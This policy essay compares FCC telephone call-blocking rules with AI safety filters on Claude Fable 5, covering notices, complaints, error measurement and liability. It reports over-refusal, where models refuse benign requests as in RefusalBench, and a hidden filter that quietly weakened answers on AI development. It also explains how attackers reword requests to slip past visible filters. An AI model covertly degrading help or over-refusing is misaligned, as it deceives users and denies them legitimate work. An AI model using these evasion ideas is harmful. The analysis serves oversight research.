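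But companies may also refuse repeated complaints when nothing important has changed about the caller or the calls. When a pharmacy sends the same reminders every Monday, the label returns because the calling pattern hasn't changed, and the pharmacy's second complaint looks like a repeat of the first. A fairer rule would treat the label's return as a new event and require the company to explain what evidence had changed.

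There seem to be no public figures on how many blocking complaints carriers receive, how many they uphold or how long they take to resolve them. In 2020 the FCC declined to make carriers report this, and suggested that callers collect the information themselves. It noted that it had received 154,000 complaints about unwanted calls that year and only a small number that seemed to concern excessive blocking. This is weak evidence that blocking errors are rare, since hardly anyone knows when a call to them has been blocked. In September 2026, FCC staff observed that carriers differ in how they notify callers and resolve disputes, and asked the public where to find good data on wrongful blocking.

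### The hidden filter on Claude Fable 5

AI users also can't complain about a filter they don't know about. When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic notified users whenever the biology or cybersecurity filters sent their requests to a weaker model. Another filter targeted requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. For those requests, Anthropic made Fable's help less effective without telling the user.

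Anthropic had disclosed this policy in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model, but it did not tell users when the filter was applied to their requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry". By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had told *Wired* that it would make the filter visible. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now be passed openly to Claude Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

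Anthropic explained that it had hidden the filter because people can probe a visible one, and making a filter robust to probing takes time. The company could aim a hidden filter more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The argument makes sense because a hidden filter may need only a narrow safety margin, which would affect fewer harmless users. If the filter is visible, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the block disappears, and then know the disguise worked. The company might therefore need a wider margin, with more false blocks. If the filter is hidden, the attacker can't easily tell which wording got full help.

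Those who are affected lose more, however, because they don't know to look elsewhere or complain. An engineer who unknowingly gets weakened help may spend a week on bad code, or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Nobody outside the company can check the claim of "very few false positives", because the people with the evidence don't know they have it. Even if the filter affected only one request in 10,000, every user who got a bad answer would have to wonder whether it was deliberate.

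Secrecy was also a poor fit for this subject because a skilled AI developer can run the code, measure its performance and compare it with another model's work. Well-funded developers, the most likely targets of such a filter, would be the best at detecting it, while a student might trust the answer. The secrecy also looked worse because Anthropic's competitors do frontier AI development.

Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals altogether. Notifying researchers of the restriction doesn't address his objection, because it doesn't justify the restriction.

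Later evidence suggests that a visible filter can also be narrow. By September, Anthropic described this one as covering a narrow set of tasks, including the infrastructure for training a model across many machines and the design of AI chips. It also has one of Anthropic's three lowest false-positive rates, though the company hasn't shown how well it resists attack. Still, hiding the filter seems mainly to have saved time before the launch, which is close to what Anthropic had said.

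### What AI users are told today

When a filter on Fable 5 or 5.1 flags a request, Anthropic tells the user that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. This is better notice than telephone customers get, because it goes directly to the person whose request was flagged.

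A notice that a request was blocked may not show the user what to fix. Anthropic's help page says that editing the previous message often helps, but a user whose uploaded report triggered the filter could reword their question many times and still be blocked.

Developers who reach the model through their own software have a problem much like the one with code 603. A refusal arrives with the status code 200, the web's normal signal for success, along with a separate "stop reason". A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a finished answer. Fallback, in which a weaker model answers the refused request, is also off by default for these developers.

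OpenAI's approach puts more emphasis on having users try again, by rephrasing the request or using a weaker model. That may solve the user's immediate problem faster than a complaint would, but no one at the company learns from it that the block was wrong.

Anthropic asks Fable users to press "Send feedback" if a block seems unrelated to the listed subjects or keeps interrupting legitimate work. It says the reports help it narrow the filters, but it doesn't promise a reply. The table compares this process with the telephone system's.

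| | Wrongly blocked call | Wrongly labelled call | Wrongly blocked Fable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds out | The caller, if its equipment reads the code; the recipient, only by asking for a list | The recipient sees the label, but the caller gets no signal | The user |
| Who hears the complaint | The recipient's carrier | The analytics engine or carrier, under voluntary standards | Anthropic |
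| Time limit | A status update within 24 hours and a decision in a reasonable time | A voluntary target of one or two business days | None |
| Does the person get an answer? | Yes | Yes, under voluntary standards | Not necessarily |
| Who benefits from a correction | One number, with one carrier | One number, with one analytics engine | Possibly everyone who asks similar questions |

AI has the advantage in the last row. When a carrier unblocks the pharmacy's number, that doesn't help other businesses it has wrongly blocked. If Anthropic learns from a report that its filter misreads questions about antidotes and retrains it, all later users can benefit. But the person who complained may wait weeks for the fix and may never hear about it.

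An AI company also can't easily copy the carrier's quick fix of exempting one number. Exempting one wording of a request would give attackers a phrase to reuse, and exempting one account amounts to verified access. The company could still tell the user whether it agrees that the block was wrong.

That need not take much staff time. In the million-request example, a filter with a 0.05% false-block rate wrongly stops about 500 requests. If one in 100 of those users complained and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each case, including a short reply, the reviews would take 75 minutes. For a billion requests, they would take about 1,250 hours. Dishonest users would complain too, so the company would need to refuse bad-faith complaints, as carriers are allowed to do.

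A closed account calls for more, because the user can't restore it by rewording a question. A toxicology student whose coursework has triggered the filter all term could lose saved work and access to the service. The telephone duties are a sensible minimum. The student should have a named place to appeal, a quick acknowledgement and a decision from a person who can restore the account, and should be able to appeal without logging in.

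### Who bothers to complain

Suppose each missed prescription reminder costs someone $1, and the pharmacy chain sends 10,000 a week. If a carrier blocks them all, the weekly loss is $10,000, so it is worth paying an employee for 20 hours to trace the fault. An AI user who loses $5 worth of time to a false block has little reason to spend ten minutes reporting it, even though the 500 wrongly blocked users in the example lose $2,500 between them.

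Businesses also have staff who watch for problems, trade associations that write to regulators and a long record of failed calls to show as evidence. Most people whose question is refused by an AI model have only that one refusal to point to, and they don't know whether anyone else had the same trouble. Some will blame their wording, while others will go to a competitor and the company may never learn why.

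A company that uses complaints as data therefore gets a distorted picture of its errors. Large customers probably have the most influence. A software firm whose engineers hit the cybersecurity filter every day can raise it with a sales representative, while a nurse with an occasional question about overdoses can't. If the company narrows its filters in response to the complaints it hears most, it may fix the nurse's problem last.

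Individuals can have influence when many of them object at once. The outcry over the hidden filter led Anthropic to change its policy within two days, whereas telephone callers waited more than five years for a single blocking code. But Anthropic's policy was in a public document that anyone could read. A few hundred scattered refusals that each look like a one-off are unlikely to cause a similar outcry.

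### What a notice can reveal without helping attackers

Several carriers and analytics companies opposed immediate notices of blocking because robocallers would get them too. The FCC replied that robocallers already watch for small signs of blocking and change numbers as soon as fewer calls connect. Honest callers often don't know why their calls are failing, so they gain much more from a notice. But the FCC refused to make carriers warn callers before blocking them, since advance warning would give robocallers time to react.

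This reasoning applies when an AI model openly refuses, since the attacker can see the refusal whether or not the company explains it. It applies less well to a hidden filter. A robocaller can easily count how many people pick up, but someone seeking help with a poison may be unable to tell a good answer from a subtly useless one.

Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has a 2% chance of getting past a filter. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 64%. If the filter is visible, the attacker knows which attempts worked, whereas a hidden filter may leave them with 50 plausible answers and no safe way to test them.

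Hiding a filter would therefore protect best in chemistry and biology, but a deliberately weakened answer could also do the most harm there to an honest person, such as a doctor asking how to treat nerve agent exposure. After an open refusal, the doctor at least knows to look elsewhere. A company could also make repeated attempts harder without deceiving anyone, for example by limiting how many flagged requests an account can send in a day or, as Anthropic does, by charging for some of them.

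How much detail a block notice gives matters more than whether one is sent. If the notice showed the filter's score, an attacker could keep rewording a request, watch the score fall from 0.95 to 0.9 to 0.8, and keep the changes that lowered it. A plain "blocked" notice gives no such guidance until an attempt gets through. Naming the words that triggered the filter would help an attacker almost as much as showing the score.

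The 603+ message is a good model for how much to reveal. It identifies who blocked the call, gives a contact and says that analytics led to the block. The sample message in Bandwidth's FAQ doesn't mention the calling pattern that caused the block. An AI notice could similarly tell users that a filter acted, what broad subject the filter covers, which model answered and where to complain.

Honest users would also benefit from knowing whether the trigger was in their message, a file or a search result. This would help an attacker locate the problem, but much less than a score would. A company could leave this detail out for the most dangerous subjects and include it for routine coding, where false blocks are common and a mistake does less harm.

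## Measuring and publishing error rates

The best-known estimates of how often US carriers wrongly block calls come from the *Report on Call Blocking*, which FCC staff issued in June 2020. TransNexus summarised these estimates as 0.2% to 0.3% of all analysed calls. Carriers and analytics companies had submitted their own figures after the FCC asked for public comments by the end of January 2020. Passages reproduced by Commsrisk show that the companies used different measures.

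| Company | Estimate of false positives | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | "Far lower than one percent" | Unclear |
| TNS | 0.2%, based on customer feedback | Calls it had rated |
| First Orion | A fraction of one percent, including missed bad calls | All analysed calls |
| Nomorobo | 0.21% in January 2020; 0.03% to 0.18% in 2019 | Landline calls |

Nomorobo's error rate rose sevenfold between June 2019 and January 2020. Its filter may have become less accurate, or more people may have reported errors. A single figure for the whole period would have hidden the change.

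### Why the denominator matters

A law-firm article on JD Supra gives the 0.2% as a share of blocked calls instead of analysed calls. False blocks as a share of blocked calls equal their share of analysed calls divided by the fraction of calls that the carrier blocks. If the carrier blocks one call in 20, false blocks that make up 0.25% of analysed calls make up 5% of blocked calls.

The table shows three readings of "0.25%" for a carrier that analyses 1,000,000 calls and blocks 50,000. It assumes 36% of the calls are unwanted, the US share for 2019 in Nomorobo's *Americans Were Bombarded by Billions of Robocalls in 2019* (2020).

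| If 0.25% is a share of | Wanted calls blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000,000 analysed calls | 2,500 | 5% |
| The 640,000 wanted calls | 1,600 | 3.2% |
| The 50,000 blocked calls | 125 | 0.25% |

TNS's *2021 Robocall Investigation Report, Sixth Edition* (2021) puts the company's volume at one billion call events a day. At that volume, an error rate of 0.2% would mean two million mistakes a day, though some would be wrong labels rather than blocks.

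Wrongful blocks as a share of all analysed requests are a nearly useless measure of an AI filter's accuracy. A filter that flags 0.05% of requests can't wrongly block more than 0.05% of them, so even if every flag were wrong, it would look five times better than a carrier with a rate of 0.25%.

### What the FCC's second report added

The FCC's 2019 order called for staff reports in June 2020 and June 2021, according to an FCC advisory committee recommendation. For the second report, the FCC asked companies how they measured the effectiveness of their blocking tools and how they protected emergency calls. It also asked how well existing tools remedied false positives, according to a comment from the American Bankers Association (2021).

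These were better questions, but the staff again depended largely on the industry for answers. According to TLP, they consulted carriers, trade associations and analytics companies. The companies again reported few false positives, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021). The first report also did not include the number of customers who used blocking tools, as TransNexus noted, although the FCC had agreed to study this.

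ACA International, the debt collectors' association, complained before the first report that the FCC was directing most of its questions to carriers and doing little fact-finding about lawful callers. One member told the association that carriers were blocking about 39% of the member's calls in the autumn of 2019, including 97,006 in a single week. Both this figure and the carriers' estimates of less than 1% could be true, because a carrier's average covers everyone's calls, and most people's calls are very different from a debt collector's. Error reports therefore need a breakdown by type of caller as well as the average.

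### Estimating false blocks

A company can estimate how many of its blocks are wrong by having people review a random sample of them. Suppose a carrier reviews 400 blocked calls and finds that customers wanted 20 of them. It would estimate that 5% of its blocks are wrong, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The margin depends on how many blocked calls the carrier reviews and hardly at all on how many it blocks, so 400 reviews give about the same precision whether it blocks 50,000 calls or a billion.

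Deciding which blocks were wrong is harder than doing the statistics, because a blocked call never took place and there is nothing to listen to. The carrier can ring the number, as AT&T's investigators do, or ask customers whether they wanted the call. It could send a random group of customers the 28-day list of blocked calls it must already provide on request, and ask them to mark the ones they wanted. The people who replied might not be typical, but the survey would still reach people who didn't know they were missing calls.

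An AI company can see the whole request but not the user's purpose, so two experts may disagree about whether a virology question was safe to answer. The company should therefore have two people judge each case separately, and it should publish how often they agree along with the error rate.

Complaints are easier to count, but they miss most errors, and some companies have made callers pay to contest blocks. In passages from the 2020 report that Commsrisk reproduces, a debt collector says that Nomorobo accepted reports of wrong blocks only from callers with paid accounts, and one carrier's call blocker asked for $500 a month to remove blocks and labels. If a company counts errors from complaints, fees like these make its filter look more accurate.

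Complaints are useful for finding clusters of errors, such as many blocked calls from one school district, but they can't be used to calculate the error rate.

### Estimating missed harms

Missed harms are much harder to count, because a company has to look for them among all the requests it allowed. Suppose a share p of allowed requests is harmful. The chance that n randomly chosen allowed requests are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if reviewers find no harm in n randomly chosen allowed requests, the company can be 95% confident that the share of allowed requests that are harmful is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

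To show that fewer than one allowed request in a million is harmful, reviewers would need to check about three million and find none that are harmful. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. This assumes reviewers recognise every harmful request. If they noticed only half, they would need to check six million.

The rule also assumes that the items are independent, and *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) shows how much that can matter. The paper presents a rule-based screen for genome-editing plans that refused none of 288 legitimate plans. Treating the plans as independent gives an upper limit of 1.03% on the wrong-refusal rate. But 280 of them came from one template with different gene names filled in, and the other eight came from two more templates. If only the three templates count as independent tests, the limit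 rises to 63.2%. Tests with artificial jailbreaks have the same problem, since 10,000 prompts from one generator provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate attacks.

A company can save work by reviewing a larger share of the allowed requests that its classifier scored as suspicious than of the rest. The invented example below covers a million allowed requests. The estimated total of harmful requests in each band is the number found divided by the fraction reviewed.

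| Classifier's score | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful requests found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate | 9,000 | 900 | 1 | 10 |
| Low | 990,000 | 990 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to about 3,000 |

From 2,890 reviews, the company learns a good deal about near misses but very little about low-scoring requests, which would include any successfully disguised harmful ones. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 990 random requests from the low-scoring band, the band could still contain about three harmful requests in every 990, or about 3,000 in total.

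A separate detector that works differently can search for harmful requests among those with low scores. Suppose one detector finds 40 harmful requests, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second detector found half of what the first one did, so its 30 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 60 harmful requests, 10 of which both detectors missed. The true number is higher if the same disguises get past both detectors.

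### Planted tests

The company can also plant its own harmful requests in live traffic and count how many the filter stops. If the filter stops all 300 in a set of independent tests, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. A carrier can do the same by placing test calls that imitate a known scam. These tests cover only attacks that somebody has thought of, but they can reveal faults that don't appear in the filter's own records.

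The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Any error rate calculated from the logs would have left out this traffic, but if Anthropic had planted a test question about weapons, the model's answer would have revealed the gap immediately. Anthropic later had a newer model scan the stored conversations and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

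### Independent tests of AI refusals

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, but they can send its models prompts already labeled harmless or harmful. An early benchmark, XSTest, used 250 handwritten safe prompts that superficially resembled dangerous ones. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, among 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

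Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested biology requests more closely in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set request the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein ("benign"), a protein from a serious pathogen ("borderline"), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens ("dual-use"). In May 2026 they gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, and a panel of three AI judges classified nearly all of the answers. A separate set of 15 prompts openly requested harmful help, which any careful model should refuse.

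Refusal rates on the main prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows six of the models. The "gap" is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate, also known as Youden's J. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would have a gap of 1.

| Model | All main prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Gap | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
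| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Kimi had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused harmless and risky targets almost equally often. Grok had the largest gap between its refusal rates for risky and harmless targets, but it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points, mostly because 4.7 refused more benign prompts. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the rate for those prompts could not rise further.

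The gap is a better measure than the refusal rate, but it rests on the debatable assumption that models should refuse the dual-use prompts. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria, which could be a step towards an antidote. If models should instead answer all 141 main prompts and refuse only the 15 openly harmful ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have the largest gap, at 0.88, and Grok's would fall to 0.54. The ranking therefore depends on where the tester draws the line between legitimate and dangerous research, much as call-blocking figures depend on what counts as a wanted call.

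Fifteen openly harmful prompts are also too few to show that a model is safe. For a model that refused all of them, the paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 95.1% to 100% for the refusal rate, but this treats five attempts at each prompt as independent. If we count only the 15 prompts as independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 20% for the miss rate.

The study reflects what a researcher would have encountered in May 2026, including any filter around the model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in a few standard forms, which suggests a filter more than case-by-case reasoning by the model. The tests were run before Claude Fable 5, so they don't cover its filters.

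The BioFirewall study shows why testers need to be careful about how they count refusals. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences: 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 83% of the stand-ins and 38% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every sequence and cleared all 482 stand-ins.

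Sonnet caught 2.4% of the toxins if we leave out the sequences it declined, and 83% if we count each refusal as a warning. For Opus, the figures are 28% and 83%. Neither method is obviously wrong, so anyone who publishes a catch rate has to state which one they used. A refusal may not mean that the model recognised a toxin, since something else about the sequence could have triggered a filter. The team's own classifier, which was built for this one task, caught 98.8% of the toxins at the same 8% false-positive rate as Opus.

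### Reading private conversations to find errors

Reviewing blocked requests means reading private conversations, most of them harmless. One reason Anthropic gave for its 30-day retention rule on Fable 5 was to identify and reduce false positives. The rule covers business customers and traffic through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic promised not to train models on the data.

Anthropic says on its help pages that it logs all human access to the data in a record that reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. If those systems flag a harmless conversation by mistake, the user may lose some privacy as well as an answer, because Anthropic may keep the conversation longer.

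Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes it as automated monitoring with the option to keep stored data in cloud systems the customer controls, phased in from autumn 2026. OpenAI had announced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

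This benefits hospitals and banks, but it makes errors harder to measure. If Anthropic's staff can't read a blocked conversation, they can't judge whether the block was wrong. They could use an automated grader, which may make the same mistakes as the filter, or ask the customer, who has an interest in calling every block a mistake. Leaving these customers out of the measurement would also bias the results, since organisations with strict privacy duties probably ask more medical and security questions than most.

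As a reasonable compromise, the customer could judge a random sample of its own blocked requests by agreed rules and send Anthropic only the totals. An outside auditor could check some of the judgements. Planted tests could show how often the safeguards miss harmful requests, without exposing anyone's messages.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much private text reviewers must read to measure them. A few hundred reviews are enough for a decent estimate of how many blocks are wrong, and the company can then keep the verdicts and delete the text. Showing that missed harm is very rare could take millions of reviews. People should probably review blocked requests, while software searches the allowed ones and passes only the most suspicious to a person.

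### What companies have to report

The FCC's staff reports relied on companies to choose their own measures. By contrast, Article 15 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires internet companies that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, with an exemption for small firms. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions, how long they took to resolve them and how many decisions they reversed.

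The Act doesn't say how to calculate the error rate. A platform that counted only successful appeals would repeat the carriers' mistake of measuring errors by complaints. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy by official EU language. This breakdown would help users whose language a filter handles badly, but with a weapons filter, attackers could use it to choose which language to try.

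AI companies mostly choose what to disclose in their models' system cards and announcements. For Fable, Anthropic has published an upper limit on how often the filters trigger and percentage reductions since launch, but not the false-block rates behind them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers the other kind of error through case studies of people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The case studies help defenders recognise an attack, but they can't show what share of misuse the company catches.

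### Figures a developer could publish

A developer has good reason to keep some details secret, including its thresholds, the scores of individual requests, the wording of attacks that worked and catch rates for narrow topics. Totals for a broad subject reveal much less. The table lists figures, with invented examples, that a developer could publish every quarter for its biology filter. The developer should delay publishing any result that reveals a weakness until it has fixed the problem.

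| Figure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Requests checked, and how many the filter blocked or sent to a weaker model | 100 million checked, 50,000 flagged |
| Results of reviewing a random sample of flags, with the sample size | Of 1,000 flags, 50 harmful, 330 harmless but blocked on purpose as a precaution, 620 harmless and blocked by mistake |
| Share of harmless requests in the subject that the filter stopped | About 47,500 of 2 million biology requests, or 2.4% |
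| Users with at least one false block | 31,000 |
| Share of planted tests that the filter stopped, with the number of separate attack methods | 97% of 2,000 tests, using 40 methods |
| Traffic that the filter failed to check | 0.02%, because of a six-hour fault |
| Complaints received, complaints upheld and typical time to a decision | 400 received, 310 upheld, median of three days |
| Effect of any change to the filter, with the old and new versions tested on the same requests | 37% fewer false blocks, and still 97% of planted tests stopped |
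| Reason for the change | Retrained classifier; same threshold and same rules on what to allow |

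## Who answers for a wrong block or a missed harm

Published error rates would show how often a filter goes wrong, but not who bears the loss. In the US, a telephone carrier that blocks a wanted call by mistake usually pays nothing if it meets certain conditions. AI developers have no such protection, mainly because they never had a duty to answer users' requests.

### From a duty to connect calls to a shield

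US communications law requires carriers' practices to be "just and reasonable", and the FCC has relied on that law to ban call blocking. When the FCC first let carriers block some calls in 2017, it repeatedly reminded them that they were responsible if they blocked too much. JD Supra's *FCC Permits Limited Blocking to Curb Unlawful Robocalls* predicted that this warning would limit how much they blocked. In 2019 the FCC ruled that blocking was generally just and reasonable if customers could opt out, but it had not yet protected carriers from liability for honest mistakes.

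Carriers said that without protection from liability they would block too little. They were inclined to start with only a subset of illegal calls, according to JD Supra's *The Next Round of the FCC's "Call Blocking by Default" Approach*. Their trade associations told the FCC that they faced "a real risk of liability" for protecting their customers. In the draft of its July 2020 order, the FCC (2020) agreed that this protection was necessary. It noted that at least one carrier had begun the blocking that the FCC allowed in 2019, but many had not.

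The carriers' argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. They wanted protection from liability, so they had reason to stress the risk, and AT&T had already blocked billions of calls without that protection. In 2025 the FCC declined to create a safe harbour for blocking do-not-originate numbers, partly because it knew of no carrier that had faced liability for such blocking since 2017. Those blocks are the easiest to defend, though, so carriers may have faced more legal risk when they blocked calls based on a score.

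### The conditions

The current rules, set out in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), protect carriers in four situations.

| What the carrier blocks | Conditions for the shield |
|---|---|
| Calls that its analytics identify as unwanted | The analytics are reasonable and consider caller ID authentication where available. Customers can opt out and know enough to decide. The carrier treats callers and competitors evenly, adds no separate charge to customers' bills and handles callers' complaints free of charge. |
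| Calls that fit a pattern highly likely to be illegal, with no opt-out | The same, except for the opt-out. The carrier also checks the pattern before blocking, has people oversee the blocking, discloses it to customers, stops once it knows the calls are probably lawful, and sends blocked callers the required code. |
| All traffic from another carrier that failed to act on an FCC warning | The other carrier did not stop the illegal traffic within 48 hours, or did not take effective steps to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. The blocking carrier tells the FCC first and gives its reasons. |
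| Lawful calls caught by accident when the FCC has ordered the carrier to block illegal traffic and anything substantially similar | The carrier follows the FCC's procedure. |

The first and third shields date from July 2020, and the second from December 2020. In 2020 only STIR/SHAKEN counted as caller ID authentication, so a carrier whose whole network used older equipment couldn't qualify for the first shield.

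To qualify for the second shield, a carrier must send a code that tells callers about a block. The first shield, which covers blocking by score with an opt-out, has no such condition, so a carrier that sends no code breaks a rule but keeps its shield under the text. None of the four shields sets a maximum error rate, so a carrier with reasonable analytics can block thousands of wanted calls and stay protected if it deals properly with complaints.

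### Who goes uncompensated

A successful complaint gets a caller's number unblocked, but the FCC's rules don't require the carrier to compensate the caller or the recipient for their losses. The carrier's legal protection covers only liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's own rules, so someone could try to sue under other law, though that would be difficult. A pharmacy, for example, usually has no contract with its customers' carriers, and a customer who does have one would need to discover the missed call and prove that it caused a loss.

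The joint letter from the American Bankers Association et al. describes two cases from before the shield existed. In May 2020 one large bank found that a number used by its car-loan business had a spam label, which led to blocked calls about debts. The bank needed more than a week to fix this. Another bank reported in November 2019 that wrong labels affected 85% of its outgoing calls across several divisions, including fraud-prevention calls. The labels came back soon after they were removed, and a permanent fix took over two months. Neither bank would have a right to compensation under today's rules. The first could use the complaints process for its blocked calls, but the second would have to rely on the industry's voluntary standards for labels.

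### Penalties for illegal calls

Carriers can also be held responsible for letting illegal calls through. They must respond within 24 hours to requests to trace a suspect call, know their customers, and take effective steps to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. If the FCC notifies a carrier of suspected illegal traffic, the carrier has at least 14 days to investigate and report back. If the traffic started with that carrier or entered the country through it, the carrier must also block those calls and any substantially similar ones.

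A carrier that fails to do this gets an initial order, which gives it at least 14 more days to respond, and then a final order. Thirty days after the final order, every carrier that receives traffic directly from the offender must refuse all of it, including lawful calls.

The threat of being cut off seems to work on some carriers. In April and May 2020, US authorities warned six companies that were bringing COVID-19 scam calls into the country that other carriers might be allowed to block all their traffic. According to the FCC, all six confirmed within 48 hours that they had stopped the calls. Others don't respond to it. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC ordered providers to block Digital Solutions, a company that had failed to address suspected illegal robocalls and correct its FCC certification.

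These penalties fall mostly on the carriers where illegal calls start or enter the country. The recipient's carrier faces no penalty when its analytics miss a robocall, because blocking by score is voluntary. The FCC argued in December 2020 that stopping illegal calls at the source would also help lawful callers, since recipients' carriers could then block less aggressively.

### How liability moves the threshold

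The best threshold for blocking a call is C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss), where the two costs include everyone's losses. A self-interested carrier will count only its own losses. The table starts from the earlier figures of $1 for a missed wanted call and 23 cents for an unwanted call that gets through. The other amounts are invented.

| Legal position | Carrier's cost per false block | Carrier's cost per missed robocall | Blocks when the chance that a call is unwanted is above |
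|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier bears everyone's losses | $1.00 | $0.23 | 81% |
| Full liability for false blocks, but only a few annoyed customers for misses | $1.00 | $0.02 | 98% |
| Shield with no conditions | $0 | $0.02 | 0% |
| Shield with complaints, and callers discover most errors | $0.05 | $0.02 | 71% |
| Shield with complaints, but callers discover a tenth as many errors | $0.005 | $0.02 | 20% |
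| The same, plus penalties for misses | $0.005 | $0.20 | 2% |

The second row shows the carriers' argument for a shield, and the third shows what lawful callers feared. Making the shield depend on complaints brings the threshold back near the right level, but only if callers discover most of the errors. The last row is the worst combination for lawful callers, and is most likely when the FCC orders a carrier to block traffic similar to known illegal calls. That carrier may be removed from the network if it blocks too little, but the rules excuse it if it accidentally blocks too much.

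In practice, no carrier would set its threshold near 0%, because customers would notice that their phones had stopped ringing. The FCC also thought the danger of over-blocking was small. In December 2020, it relied on the experience of a carrier that was already blocking calls across its wholesale network and had received only a "small handful of complaints", fewer than ten of which warranted a remedy. The FCC took this as good evidence and rejected objections from credit unions, alarm companies and others. But at the time most blocked callers got no clear signal of who had blocked them, so the low count fits the fifth row as well as the fourth. There seem to be no public figures on whether wrongful blocking rose after the shields took effect.

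### What AI developers owe

No US or EU rule in force seems to require an AI developer to answer a harmless request or to compensate someone for a false block. However, discrimination law restricts the grounds on which a company can refuse service, and paying customers may have a claim under contract or consumer law if the service falls well short of what the company promised. A claim over a few blocked questions would probably fail if the company had warned that its filters were deliberately broad, as Anthropic does for Fable.

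Developers' legal duties are more definite for missed harms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Neither law limits false blocks. People hurt because a safeguard missed a harmful request might also sue, but the question of when a developer would be liable is far from settled.

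AI developers therefore already have most of the protection that carriers gained in 2020. Hardly anyone can bring a claim against them for a false block, so they don't need legal protection from such claims.

### The June 2026 suspension

Governments can also put pressure on a developer without suing or fining it. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government responded to the Amazon researchers' report by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days (Poireault, 2026: *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). It had already let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure resume using Mythos 5.

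Government pressure was probably the main reason Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier that made more false blocks. Poireault describes the new limits as a response to the government's concerns, and Anthropic maintained that the method had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. Without the suspension, the company would have had much less reason to accept more false blocks so quickly.

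An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a suspension costs a company $200 million, and a stricter filter lowers the chance of another one by one percentage point, which makes the filter worth $2 million to the company. If each false block costs the company two cents in revenue, it has a financial reason to accept up to 100 million more of them. If each one also costs a user $5 in lost time, 100 million false blocks would cost users $500 million.

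The government's process was also much harsher than the one for carriers, who get at least 28 days to respond before a final order. Moving faster may be justified with AI, because a serious cyberattack could do great damage within hours. But the response should depend on how much the weakness adds to what attackers can already do, which was apparently little in this case. The company has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is and deciding how developers should respond. If governments adopted something like it, they might reserve worldwide suspensions for the worst cases.

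### Customers, rivals and ridicule

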